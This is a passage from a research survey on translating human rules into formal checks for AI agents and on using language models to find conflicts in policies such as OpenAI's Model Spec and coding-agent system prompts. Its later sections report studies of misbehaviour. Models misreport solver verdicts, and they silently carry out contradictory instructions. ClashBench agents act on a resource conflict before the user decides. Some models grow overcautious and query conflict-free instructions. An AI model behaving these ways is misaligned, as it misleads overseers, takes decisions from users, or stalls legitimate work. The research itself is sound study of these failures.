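Even a checker that always gives a definite answer only checks formulas, which a person or a language model wrote from English sentences such as H1 ("never send patient data outside the hospital"). The formulas may not mean the same thing as the sentences. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) makes the general point that a sound solver certifies what follows from an encoding, but not that the encoding represents the original problem accurately.

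Suppose the hospital's programmer writes H1 as a ban on sending anything from the database field `patient_name`. H could then give S the patient's date of birth and bed number, S could identify the patient from them, and the morphine sale could go ahead. The solver would correctly report that this trace breaks no formula, but the hospital's privacy officer would call it a breach, so the verdict is a false "compatible". If the programmer instead bans every message that mentions a drug, in case it hints at someone's illness, H can't even ask for a quote for paracetamol, and the verdict is a false "conflict". A false "conflict" loses the hospital a purchase or takes up staff time, whereas a false "compatible" may be discovered only after the agents have caused harm.

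### Must, should and may

Most formal languages for rules can express "must", "must not" and "may", but have no equivalent of "should". Suppose the purchasing manual has a rule that H should get three quotes. Under a convention used in IETF standards since 1997, "should" means that a party may depart from the instruction for a good reason, after weighing the consequences. Translating "should" as "must" creates a false conflict whenever only two suppliers have stock, while leaving the rule out lets H accept the first quote every time. A faithful translation would need a list of the good reasons, which the manual doesn't contain.

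Formalisation can also lose permissions. Aldewereld and colleagues translate each obligation and prohibition into a condition that signals a violation, and leave permissions out because nobody can violate one. This is harmless when a permission only repeats the default. But if its author meant it as an exception to a ban, the ban now applies in full. The word "may" is also ambiguous, since "the supplier may not deliver on Sundays" can be a prohibition or a warning that the supplier might not deliver.

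Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, translated clauses from real confidentiality agreements into first-order logic. They acknowledge that this logic collapses normative distinctions and suggest deontic logic as a richer alternative. However, standard deontic logic can't describe a conflict without contradiction.

### Defaults and unstated exceptions

People who write rules leave out what they expect every reader to know. For example, Wang and colleagues write that lawyers normally read a contractual duty as excluding illegal conduct, even if the contract doesn't mention it. Suppose S must deliver every order within a day, and the law forbids delivering morphine to a buyer without a licence. A lawyer sees no conflict when an unlicensed buyer orders morphine, but a solver reports one unless somebody has written the exception into the formula.

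Wang and colleagues measured how often contracts rely on unstated assumptions. They took 400 examples from a public dataset, each pairing a contract clause with a statement and a label for whether the statement follows from the clause, and relabelled them under strict logic. In 71 examples, a statement originally labelled as following from the clause no longer did, because the inference needed an assumption that the text left out.

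One clause lets the recipient of confidential information use it only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. A reader might infer that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, but this assumes that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Even people with training in logic find it hard to decide when a text needs an extra assumption like this. The two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether such an assumption was needed.

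A list raises a similar question, because its author may not have meant it to be complete. In an example from *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a musician lets her band and her producer download an unreleased album. Unless the text also excludes everyone else, a translator has to decide whether a fan may download it. The same goes for a manual that names two suppliers H may use and doesn't mention a third.

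A rule's exceptions can also be in another paragraph, or not be written yet. *From Human Regulations to Regulated Software Agents' Behaviour* (Vázquez-Salceda, 2005) quotes an article of law that requires a record of every automated procurement, unless the justice minister has granted a dispensation by decree. A later paragraph of the article exempts another group of cases, so someone who formalises the article one sentence at a time will get the main rule wrong. Even a perfect formalisation becomes wrong when the minister issues a new decree, although the article hasn't changed.

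### No vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued in 1958 that a general word has a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, where the word's meaning doesn't determine whether it applies. He later called this property open texture, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

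Lon Fuller, Hart's main critic, replied that even the core may be less settled than it looks. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a truck used in the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but the rule was probably never meant to cover it.

A formula carries the word across without settling any of this:

vehicle(*x*) → ¬enter(*x*, park)

Before a program can apply the formula, someone has to specify which objects make vehicle(*x*) true. If the programmer lists only cars, motorcycles and trucks, the program treats everything else as not a vehicle, so it admits electric scooters. By leaving scooters off the list, the programmer has made a legal decision, perhaps without noticing.

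Open texture differs from ordinary ambiguity. A translator can ask whoever wrote "may not deliver on Sundays" which of the two meanings they intended, but whoever wrote the park rule may never have thought about electric scooters. Longer definitions reduce the number of doubtful cases, but new inventions and practices keep adding more.

"Patient data" has an open texture too. The term clearly covers a patient's name and clearly excludes the price of paracetamol. It is less clear whether it covers a coded patient number, or a message that gives only the ward and the time of an operation.

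### Words that call for a judgement

Words such as "harmful", "reasonable" and "appropriate" have doubtful cases too, and applying them also requires judging what is good or bad in the circumstances. Suppose H's instructions forbid harmful orders. If the programmer translates this as a ban on ordering substances that can kill, H can't buy morphine, and the checker reports a false conflict. If the programmer exempts all medicines, H may order 50 times what the ward normally uses. A limit on quantities would prevent that, but would also block a justified large order after a train crash.

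Vázquez-Salceda gives the example of Spain's national transplant organisation, which must ensure that the distribution of organs is "appropriate". He translates this into two duties that software can handle: to ensure the quality of the organ and to ensure its compatibility with the recipient. Both seem necessary, but a system could fulfil them while giving every suitable organ to patients of the same hospital, which few people would call appropriate.

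### Rules about actions that no procedure contains

Spanish transplant rules forbid discriminating between potential recipients because of age. Vázquez-Salceda writes this as F(discriminate(*x*, *y*, age)), where F marks a prohibition. The procedure for distributing organs has steps such as assigning an organ to a recipient, but no step called "discriminate". A checker that searches the procedure for the forbidden action will therefore find no violation, even if the procedure rejects everyone over 60.

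To close this abstraction gap, someone has to restate the ban in terms of the steps that do exist. There are several ways to do so, and they disagree:

| Translation of the ban | What it misses or blocks |
|---|---|
| The assignment step must not use a patient's age | Allows it to use the year a patient retired |
| Two patients who differ only in age must have the same priority | Allows it to use the year a patient retired, if that counts as another difference |
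| Patients of all ages must receive organs at similar rates | May block a medical test that more older patients fail |

If the hospital also has a duty to give each organ to the patient most likely to benefit, that duty may conflict with the translation about similar rates but not with the one about using a patient's age. Whether the hospital's own rules conflict then depends on which translation is chosen.

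The translations about priority and rates compare what happens to different patients, so no single trace can violate them. The definitions of compatibility used so far apply to one trace at a time and would have to be extended to cover such rules.

Vázquez-Salceda identifies five kinds of abstraction in rules. A rule can name an abstract action, use vague terms, omit when someone must act, omit who must act, or concern something that the organisation can't control or verify. He recommends turning the statute into concrete rules, then turning those rules into a procedure, and keeping a record that links each step of the procedure to the law behind it.

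Sometimes an agent's available actions are too coarse for any translation of a rule to work. *MANTRA*, which uses a language model to turn manuals into tests for agents, includes an airline safety manual that tells the crew not to inform passengers about bomb threats. The agent has a tool for making announcements, but banning it would also stop routine announcements. Banning a particular sentence would be useless because the agent could reword it. The researchers concluded that no check on the agent's tool calls could capture the rule.

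### When two owners use the same word differently

With two agents, each owner's translation can be faithful and the comparison can still go wrong. H1 forbids H to send patient data, and S1 forbids S to give a quote for morphine until it knows which patient the drug is for. Suppose H offers a coded patient number, which the hospital can match to a name but the supplier can't. The outcome depends on how each owner reads its own rule:

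| | For S, the code identifies the patient | For S, the code does not identify the patient |
|---|---|---|
| For H, the code is not patient data | H sends the code, S quotes and the sale goes ahead | H may send the code, but S still can't quote |
| For H, the code is patient data | H can't send the code | H can't send the code, and it wouldn't help |

The deadlock disappears in only one of the four cases, and neither owner's reading is obviously right. The supplier may just want to link repeat orders for the same person, which a code allows, or it may need a name for its records. The hospital may think the code protects its patients, but its lawyer may point out that the GDPR generally treats coded data as personal if someone could link it back to a person.

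One of two ways a translator can hide the question is to use a single symbol, `patient_data`, for both what H must not send and what S must receive. The solver then reports a deadlock even if both owners would have accepted a code, in which case the conflict is false.

The other is to use two symbols, `patient_data` for H1 and `patient_identity` for S1, without stating how they are related. The solver treats them as independent, so it finds a trace in which H sends the patient's identity but no patient data, and reports that the agents are compatible. Language models make this mistake by accident. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes `like` in one formula and `likes` in another.

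A better translation lists the things H could actually send, such as a name, a code or a ward, and records separately whether each counts as patient data for H and whether it identifies the patient for S. Where an owner hasn't decided, the checker can test two extreme readings for weak compatibility:

- Under the strict reading, every doubtful item is patient data for H, and none identifies the patient for S.
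- Under the generous reading, no doubtful item is patient data for H, and every one identifies the patient for S.

A wider meaning of "patient data" can only remove compliant traces, and a wider meaning of "identifies the patient" can only add them. If the agents are compatible under the strict reading, they are therefore compatible under every other. If they are incompatible under the generous reading, no choice of meanings will help. Ten undecided yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers, but two checks may be enough. (The shortcut fails for a word whose wider meaning adds some traces and removes others, as it might if the hospital also had a duty to send certain patient data to a regulator.)

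The morphine purchase deadlocks under the strict reading and goes through under the generous one. The checker can then send both owners a precise question: does a coded patient number count?

### How accurately language models translate policies

Translating rules by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it with language models, a task they call autoformalisation. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), of the company Sondera, had one model translate an 88-rule policy into Cedar, a language for access rules from Amazon Web Services. The policy was for agents that work with medical records, and other researchers had already written safeguards for 23 of its rules by hand. A program checked the translation for errors and contradictions, and other models judged whether it matched the original text.

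Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded agent runs against the translated Cedar rules. In one set of 300 runs, the hand-written safeguards had already prevented every violation of their 23 rules. The Cedar rules blocked 167 of these runs, including 85 of the 86 in which the agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues attribute the blocks to broader coverage of the policy. But rules that block nearly every change might also be too strict, and the experiment had no correct translation to compare them with.

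The choice of formal language causes further losses. Cedar evaluates each request without reference to earlier ones, so it can't directly express H2, which requires a quote before an order. Other software would have to record the quote and pass that fact to Cedar with each order.

Vatsa and colleagues did have correct answers to compare with. In their system, AutoCedar, a model breaks a policy into single conditions, and a person or another model must approve each one. Software combines the approved conditions into a target that specifies which requests the final policy must allow and which it must deny. A model then writes the policy, and a verifier checks it against the target.

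On 200 test cases, AutoCedar produced a policy equivalent to the correct one in 178, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. All 197 policies that AutoCedar completed passed verification against their targets, but 19 of them, nearly one in ten, did not match what the text meant because the target itself was wrong. In 16 of those, the target required access that the correct policy denied. The test texts were clearer than most real policies because a model had written them from structured specifications.

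In the album example, if the translator gives each user a role and lets anyone whose role is "band member" download the album, members of every other band can download it too. Later checks cannot detect this error because they all use the same vocabulary. The correct version must link the album to its own band.

Contracts proved harder to formalise. Wang and colleagues had five models translate clauses and statements into logic, then used a solver to decide whether each statement followed. The answers were wrong in 25.5% of cases with the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 63.2% with the worst, a small Llama model. Some translations omitted necessary assumptions, others added invented ones, and some wouldn't run. Stronger models have appeared since and probably make fewer programming errors, but they can't read an assumption from a contract that doesn't state it.

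### Comparing independent translations

When nobody has a correct translation, one remedy is to make several and compare them. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, did this for 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. A model translated each requirement five times, and a solver compared the results. If A and B are two translations and C contains the background facts, such as that flow rates can't be negative, the translations agree when neither of these formulas can be true:

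C ∧ A ∧ ¬B  and  C ∧ B ∧ ¬A

If two translations differ, the solver returns a situation that one allows and the other doesn't. The translations disagreed for 12 of the 64 requirements. In one case, the text set one limit for flow rates of "0 to 200" millilitres a minute and another for "200 to 400", and the translations differed over what should happen at exactly 200. The model used such examples to reword the requirements until all five translations agreed. A person still has to review the result, because the agreed reading may not be the one the engineers intended.

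Hall and Eiers also tested whether searching for contradictions would reveal mistakes. They altered each of the 64 requirements in turn, for example by reversing what the machine should do when its fluid gets too cold. None of the altered sets contained a contradiction. Comparing each altered formula with the original exposed 63 of the 64 changes, but a hospital translating its policy for the first time has no trusted original formula to compare against.

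*MANTRA* compares two translations of the same part of a manual. A language model writes one as a list of checks for a particular task and the other, separately, as a model of which actions are possible in which circumstances. A solver then looks for traces of up to 16 steps on which the two give different results. In one case, the checks omitted the rule that an agent must look up the stock before assigning a warehouse worker. The solver found a trace with these steps reversed, and the system added the missing rule.

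The researchers generated 703 test cases from six manuals. After up to five rounds of repairs, 297 cases passed the comparison in both directions. The other 406 were not necessarily wrong, since more rounds or a human reviewer might have resolved them. The researchers inspected the 297 by hand and kept 285, some after edits. They found no case in which the model had invented the same false rule in both descriptions.

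They found errors that the comparison had missed. Some checks required an exact string, so an address ending in "United Kingdom" failed a check for "UK". Another check required an agent to give a diabetic patient cookies, although the manual elsewhere listed several other foods high in glucose. The comparison could not reveal this omission because both descriptions were based on an excerpt that lacked the list.

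Agreement between translations proves that the formulas allow the same behaviour, though in *MANTRA*'s case only within 16 steps. It is weaker evidence that the formulas are correct if the translators tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two translations has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, they agree on the same error at most 1% of the time. But if both come from a model that habitually takes "patient data" to mean names, they could agree on the same error up to 10% of the time. Two owners who have their rules translated twice should use different translators, such as a lawyer and a model, and give both the complete documents.

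### Why formalise at all

A translator can meet the objection that formalisation settles questions too early by keeping both a strict and a generous reading of a rule. The hospital may have written "patient data" rather than a list so that its privacy officer could decide doubtful cases as they arose. The two readings leave those cases open and show whether they matter for the task. If H is buying paracetamol, they don't, because S gives the quote without asking about a patient.

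The rules could instead stay in prose for a language model to judge, but then nobody may notice that a question has arisen. The hospital and the supplier can agree that "patient data needs protection" while meaning different things by it. A formula can't be evaluated until someone decides whether the code counts or marks it as undecided. The dialysis requirements had been published for years before the solver found the gap at 200 millilitres a minute and produced a case that an engineer could settle in a sentence.

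Wang and colleagues propose a similar use of solvers for contracts. The solver would find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change its verdict, and a lawyer would accept or reject them, so lawyers would not have to write down all their background knowledge in advance. For the morphine purchase, those assumptions would be that for H a coded number is not patient data, and that for S it identifies the patient.

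Formal rules are also easier to correct. AutoCedar links every condition to the sentence it came from, so when a reviewer finds a mistake, only the affected conditions need to be approved again. The software then checks a new policy against the whole revised target. People need help reading the resulting policies, though. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) reports a user study in which a tool that summarises which requests a policy allows raised reviewers' accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest task.

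Finally, the verdict is repeatable. The hospital and the supplier can each run the same formulas through a solver on their own computers, and if they get different answers, they know that the inputs or the software differ. A language model can't be relied on to report what the solver found. When Wang and colleagues asked models to run the solver and report its verdict, every model gave answers the solver had not produced, at rates from 15.3% to 52.5%. The owners should run the solver themselves and keep its output with the formulas.

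## Using language models to find conflicts in written rules

Translating rules into logic can lose distinctions such as the one between "must" and "should". A language model can instead look for conflicts in the original English rules. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to OpenAI's Model Spec. Its system, VeriSpec, found five conflicts in the version dated 18 August 2026.

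### OpenAI's chain of command

Each section of the Model Spec has one of five authority levels, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user or guideline. OpenAI calls this order the chain of command. If two rules conflict, the one with the higher level prevails, which applies the maxim lex superior within a single document. For example, if a root-level rule forbids helping anyone build a weapon and a user-level rule requires the model to follow the user's instructions, the model must refuse a user who asks for help building a weapon.

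The chain of command can't settle a conflict between two rules at the same level, so Xie and colleagues looked only for such conflicts. They identified 405 rules. Of the 81,810 possible pairs, about 27,600 contain two rules at the same level.

For each rule, they recorded when it applies, what it requires, and any examples, definitions or exceptions elsewhere in the document that affect its meaning. They then sorted the rules by topic into 32 groups of 5 to 26. The median group has 16 rules, which make 120 pairs, few enough for a model to consider in one request.

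Claude Opus 5 read each group five times. To report a conflict, it had to supply:

- a witness, meaning a concrete situation in which both rules apply;
- an argument that no response could satisfy both rules;
- an argument that nothing in the surrounding context settles the matter.

The first two requirements amount to the test of joint compliance. The third is needed because an exception or a worked example elsewhere in the document often resolves an apparent conflict.

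The model reported 13 different conflicts. Two reviewers examined each one and confirmed five, or 38.5%. Xie and colleagues sent these to OpenAI, whose developers responded positively and began discussing them internally.

The same model did much worse with simpler methods:

| What the model read | What it had to supply | Reported | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document, as a coding agent | A list of conflicts | 9 | 0 |
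| Whole document, in one prompt | A list of conflicts | 16 | 0 |
| Original text, by section | All three parts | 10 | 1 |
| Extracted rules, by section | All three parts | 8 | 1 |
| Extracted rules, by topic | A free explanation | 221 | 3 |
| Extracted rules, by topic (VeriSpec) | All three parts | 13 | 5 |

Reading the document section by section missed conflicts between rules in different sections. Without the three-part requirement, reviewers had to read about 74 reports for every real conflict, compared with fewer than three for VeriSpec. The two methods cost about the same to run ($47 and $56), so VeriSpec mainly saved reviewers' time.

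### Broken code and other confirmed conflicts

One of the confirmed conflicts concerns a user who pastes in a program with a syntax error, a mistake that stops it from running. The user asks the model to add explanatory comments and return only the code. Two user-level rules apply:

- when transforming a text, the model should not change anything that nobody asked it to change;
- code that people intend to run should typically have no syntax errors.

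Leaving the error in breaks the second rule, and correcting it breaks the first. The model can't explain the problem outside the code because the user asked for code only, and an explanation wouldn't make the program run. Both rules have the same authority, and Xie and colleagues found nothing else in the document that gives one priority over the other.

However, the word "typically" could allow an exception for code that was already broken when the user supplied it. The model could then obey both rules by leaving the error alone.

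Another conflict arises when a developer's software sends the model "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" to translate. One rule is to translate without comment if a program will read the output, and another is to point out false premises. In a third case, a law requires the model to leave something out and forbids it to mention the omission, but the Model Spec requires it to disclose such omissions.

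At least one of the five is not a conflict under the narrow definition. In it, a mother describes putting her child at risk and asks the model to tell her she isn't a bad mother. One rule says the model may follow norms of politeness, and another forbids flattery. The first rule only gives permission, so the model can obey both by not reassuring her. Elhag, Breuker and Brouwer would call this an inconsistency. Excluding it leaves four confirmed conflicts out of 13, or 31%.

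### System prompts that grew piece by piece

*Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) studied the system prompts of three coding agents. The longest, for Anthropic's Claude Code, had 1,490 lines. Mason divided it into 56 blocks, labelled each by topic and by whether it required, forbade or advised something, and compared blocks on related topics.

This revealed 21 problems. Thirteen were instructions repeated in slightly different words. These do no harm at first, but they can come into conflict when someone edits one copy and forgets the others.

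Four were direct contradictions about a to-do list tool. A general section told the agent always to use the tool, while the instructions for saving finished code and submitting it for review told the agent never to use it. Mason considers these critical because an agent doing that work must break one of the instructions. But the ban applies to fewer cases, so under lex specialis it is an exception to the general instruction, and the agent can obey both. Under VeriSpec's third requirement, a checker would have to address this exception before reporting a conflict.

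Another problem resembles the morphine deadlock. In "plan mode", the agent may not use its file-editing tools, and a general rule forbids it to work on files through the command line. The two bans don't contradict each other, but together they leave the agent no way to edit a file. Mason judged that simple software could have found the other 20 problems by comparing topics and words such as "always" and "never", but this one required reasoning about what the agent could still do.

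Mason also gave the three prompts to a series of language models and asked them to note anything interesting. Each model saw the earlier findings and was told not to repeat them. This produced 152 findings for 27 cents. One was that Google's Gemini CLI had to explain every tool call in a sentence but keep its output under three lines, which is impossible when a task needs many calls.

In October 2026, Mason corrected several statements in the original paper. Nobody had recorded a verdict on each of the 152 findings, so the proportion that are real is unknown. The models also did not confirm one another's findings, because they had instructions not to repeat them.

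### Why false alarms outnumber real conflicts

Researchers have also long searched privacy policies for contradictions. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares two older programs, PolicyLint and PoliGraph, with language models on the policies of ten popular apps. PolicyLint reported five contradictions, all of them false. PoliGraph, which filters PolicyLint's results, rejected all five.

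GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each tested with a short and a detailed prompt, together found 18 real contradictions. For example, TikTok's policy ruled out sharing personal information for a certain kind of targeted advertising, but a long sentence elsewhere allowed sharing with business partners for purposes including advertising.

However, the models' precision, the proportion of their reports that were correct, ranged from only 9% to 26%. With the short prompt, one false report concerned WhatsApp's policy, which names an Irish company as the service provider in Europe but directs privacy questions to an American one. The detailed prompt, which defined "contradiction", reduced GPT-5.2's reports from 44 to 19 and raised its precision from 9% to 26%.

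Models do far better on artificial tests. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took 100 detailed instructions for tasks such as writing an email and added requirements that contradicted the existing ones. For example, an email might have to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten. Models were graded by F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the conflicts and raises few false alarms. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 87.3%.

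Much of the gap arises because conflicts between real rules are rare, while about half the instructions in each of these tests contained one. Suppose a rule book has 4,000 pairs of related rules, of which five conflict. A model that finds all five and wrongly flags only 2% of the others will report about 80 false conflicts, so its precision will be about 6%.

The artificial conflicts were also unusually clear, because the people who checked them rewrote any that were ambiguous, such as a demand for a "brief" email of 150 to 200 words. Rules about "patient data" or "binding quotes" contain many similar ambiguities.

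### How many conflicts do the models miss?

Since He, Zhang and colleagues planted the conflicts themselves, they could count how many each model missed. Xie and colleagues could not do this, because nobody has a complete list of the conflicts in the Model Spec. Nobody has such a list for the privacy policies or the system prompts either.

Repeating a search with different models and prompts gives some indication of whether many contradictions were missed. Of the 18 contradictions that Aryal and colleagues confirmed, 15 were each found with only one of the four combinations of model and prompt. Ecologists use a similar clue when they count species. If most of the species in a survey appeared only once, the survey probably missed many others.

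VeriSpec's results show the same pattern. Its five readings of every group produced 17 reports, which Xie and colleagues merged into 13 different conflicts, so at least nine of the 13 appeared only once. Xie and colleagues write that the total levelled off at the fifth reading, but that was the last one, and with so little repetition a sixth could easily have added more. This would matter less if the five confirmed conflicts were among those that appeared repeatedly.

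Models may be especially likely to miss a conflict when the rules' wording doesn't overlap. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) describes one such case from a study of rules for writing short programs. One rule's scope was unclear, and two models applied it so broadly that they overturned a decision recorded in another rule. When Mitsui asked the models to reconcile the two rules from their text, they found no problem in any of five attempts. Running the program on a saved example revealed the conflict immediately. The case involved only one pair of rules, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

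### Noticing a conflict without reporting it

A model that can find a conflict when asked may still ignore it while doing a task. He, Zhang and colleagues also gave models the contradictory instructions without asking them to look for conflicts. When an instruction contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o carried out part of it without mentioning the problem in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but it told the user about the conflict in only 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and choosing a solution itself in 9%.

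Telling the models to check for conflicts first made them too cautious. GPT-4o then asked for clarification on 96% of the instructions with a conflict, but also on 40% of those without one. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 84% and 22%.

Agents can also notice a conflict and act before anyone has settled it. *ClashBench* (2026) tests conflicts over resources, not rules, in which an agent needs a resource that another process is already using. In 65.6% of the runs where the agent reported the conflict, it interfered with the other process before the user had decided what to do. It stopped and left the decision to the user in only 19.4% of those runs.

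Mason argues that an agent should not check the instructions it carries out, because it smooths over contradictions to get on with its work. These results support a separate check before the task begins. H might recognise a conflict between its rules if the hospital asked, but the hospital can't count on H to raise it halfway through a purchase.

### Disagreement between models as a clue

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in the Model Spec by studying how models behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs.

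Twelve models answered each request. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 6 for how strongly they favoured each value, and the spread of the scores measured the disagreement. The idea is that clear rules should lead models trained on them to similar answers. If the answers vary widely and all break the rules, the rules may be at fault.

Three language models then judged whether the answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. By majority vote, all five answers failed for 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement, compared with 0.7% of those with the least. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues examined some of these requests and found contradictions in the document. For example, it tells models to assume that users have good intentions, but to withhold dangerous information. These instructions conflict when a question could come from either a legitimate researcher or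 someone planning harm.

Xie and colleagues object that models' behaviour is only indirect evidence about a document. Models may disagree because their training or abilities differ, and OpenAI doesn't disclose which version of the Model Spec it used to train each model. Conversely, all the models might resolve a real conflict in the same way, which would hide it.

This objection is sound, because a conflict exists only if no possible answer complies, and five failed answers don't rule out a sixth that would comply. For example, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues describe a case in which all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec tells them to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. If writing the essay would have complied, the rules don't conflict in this case and the models failed to follow them. Disagreement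 is still useful for finding situations where the rules need a closer reading.

The judges often disagreed too. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict 68% to 77% of the time, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Many of these disagreements came from unclear terms. In one case, a model had written a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at the parent's request. One judge found no false statements in it, while another counted the omission itself as a breach of the duty to be accurate. The hospital and the supplier could find unclear terms the same way, by asking several models whether a coded patient number is patient data and checking whether their answers differ.

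### Reading "must", "should" and "may"

A model that misunderstands duties and permissions will also misjudge conflicts between them. Researchers have been training software to recognise duties since at least 2018, when Chalkidis and colleagues used a neural network to label obligations and prohibitions in contracts (cited in Park, Lee and Choi, 2025, *Deontological Keyword Bias*). A checker can use such labels to choose which sentences to compare, but it must still work out whether they conflict.

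Park and colleagues found that language models rely too heavily on words such as "must" and "should" when judging whether a sentence expresses a duty. GPT-4o classified only 2% of a set of everyday sentences as expressing a duty, but 98% once the researchers had added such a word. These words influenced people too, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (a clear obligation), people rated the sentences with these words 3.33 on average, while GPT-4o rated them 4.90.

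This bias could cause both kinds of error. A model that reads "should" as "must" will report false conflicts. It may also overlook a duty that lacks the expected words. When Park and colleagues removed the modal words from sentences about real duties, GPT-4o recognised only 6% of them. The supplier might well write S2 without "must", as "we delete buyers' personal data after 30 days".

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando et al., 2025) tested whether models draw correct conclusions from rules. GPT-4o, the best of five models, answered 97% of 640 short problems correctly when the prompt included worked examples, and 84% when it didn't. Most of the models had trouble inferring that an obligatory action is permitted, partly because of how the problems were worded. For example, GPT-4o did not infer that someone who must look after their health "can choose to" do so, and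 many people wouldn't either.

The inference from "required" to "permitted" is another form of axiom D, the principle of standard deontic logic that rules out conflicts. A checker can use it to show that two rules conflict. If H must keep a message, keeping it should be permitted, so a ban on keeping it conflicts with the requirement. But a checker that assumes H's rules already satisfy the principle may conclude that the ban can't apply, and so fail to report the conflict.

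Unusual rules caused more errors. Without worked examples, GPT-4o solved 94% of the problems that matched common sense but only 72% of those that contradicted it, such as one stating that parents have no obligation to care for their children. Company rules can also look strange to an outsider, and a checker has to apply them as written. Both studies used models from around 2024, and newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes.

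### Two rule sets with different owners

No published study appears to have tested whether a language model can find conflicts between the rule sets of two agents with different owners. The closest equivalent is a set of scripts in IBM's *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), which compare two policies for an AI application's replies and flag anything that one allows and the other forbids. This comparison suits policies that might govern the same application, but it would raise false alarms for H and S, because the hospital may let H discuss a topic that the supplier forbids S to discuss.

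*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) reviews systems in which several agents settle differences between their policies using fixed rules, voting or a language model. None of these systems offers formal guarantees when the policies are of different kinds, such as a content guideline and a strict limit on access.

VeriSpec would need several changes to compare H's rules with S's. It uses the chain of command to exclude about two-thirds of the pairs, but no chain of command covers both a hospital and its supplier. If each owner had 405 rules, VeriSpec would have 164,025 cross-owner pairs and could not exclude any of them by rank. It would also have to keep each side's context separate, because an exception in the hospital's privacy policy can clarify what H1 means but can't release S from S1.

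Even if the owners agreed on a ranking, a model might not apply it reliably. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks with conflicting instructions at up to 12 levels of authority. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 42.7% of the tasks correctly. The scoring was strict, since one mistake among many instructions failed the task. But according to *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), no model tested followed a declared ranking of even two levels in as many as 95% of its usable replies. Both studies measured whether models obey a ranking, which may be harder than stating which of two rules ranks higher.

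The definition of a conflict would have to change as well. VeriSpec looks for two rules that a single assistant can't obey together. If it ignored which agent each rule binds, it would wrongly report H3 and S2 as a conflict. It would also miss the morphine deadlock, in which no two rules conflict.

It is better to ask the model for a trace that completes the purchase without breaking any rule. If the model proposes one, people or software can check each step against each rule. With six steps and five rules, that is only 30 small checks. If the model finds no trace, it should explain what blocks each route, as in "S can't quote until H names the patient, and H may not name the patient". The owners can check that explanation too, but they would also need to check whether the model missed a route.

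Researchers could measure how often this method fails by planting conflicts, as He, Zhang and colleagues did. They could start with pairs of rule sets that a solver has shown to be compatible for a given task, then make the task impossible for some pairs by adding a rule. The tests should include deadlocks among three or more rules, and rules that describe the same thing in different words. Most of the pairs should remain compatible, so the rate of false alarms is realistic.

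## Unforeseen actions, third parties and changing rules

A solver or a language model can compare only the possible actions, agents and rules that someone has given it. A real purchase may include an action that nobody listed, a courier that nobody mentioned or a rule that the supplier has since changed. Only some verdicts about whether the rules conflict remain correct in these cases.

### Actions that nobody listed

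Suppose roadworks close the hospital's goods entrance on the day S is due to deliver paracetamol, and H asks S to send the van to the ambulance entrance instead. Neither rule set covers diverting a delivery, so the outcome depends on each owner's default. The hospital uses default-allow, which lets an agent do anything the rules don't forbid. The supplier uses default-deny, which lets an agent do only what the rules allow. H is therefore allowed to ask for the diversion, but S is not allowed to agree to it.

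A checker that applies one default to both agents gets this case wrong. With default-allow for both, it finds a trace in which S diverts the van, and reports that the agents are compatible. With default-deny for both, it correctly reports that the delivery will fail, but it also recommends that the hospital permit a request that H is already allowed to make. The checker needs each agent's default as input, as well as its rules.

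The default also determines which earlier verdicts survive when an agent thinks of something new:

| Earlier verdict | Both agents default-allow | Both agents default-deny |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly compatible | Stands | Stands |
| Not weakly compatible | May be wrong | Stands until an owner permits the new action |
| Robustly compatible | May be wrong | Stands until an owner permits the new action |

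A witness trace doesn't use the new action, so it still proves weak compatibility. But under default-allow, the new action may open a route that the check didn't cover or give a partner a new way to obstruct the task. If H has default-allow and S has default-deny, only H can take the new action. H's strategy for completing the task therefore still works, but S's strategy may fail if H takes that action.

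The roadworks are an event, not an action by either agent. They close the route that the original witness relied on, and no default protects against that.

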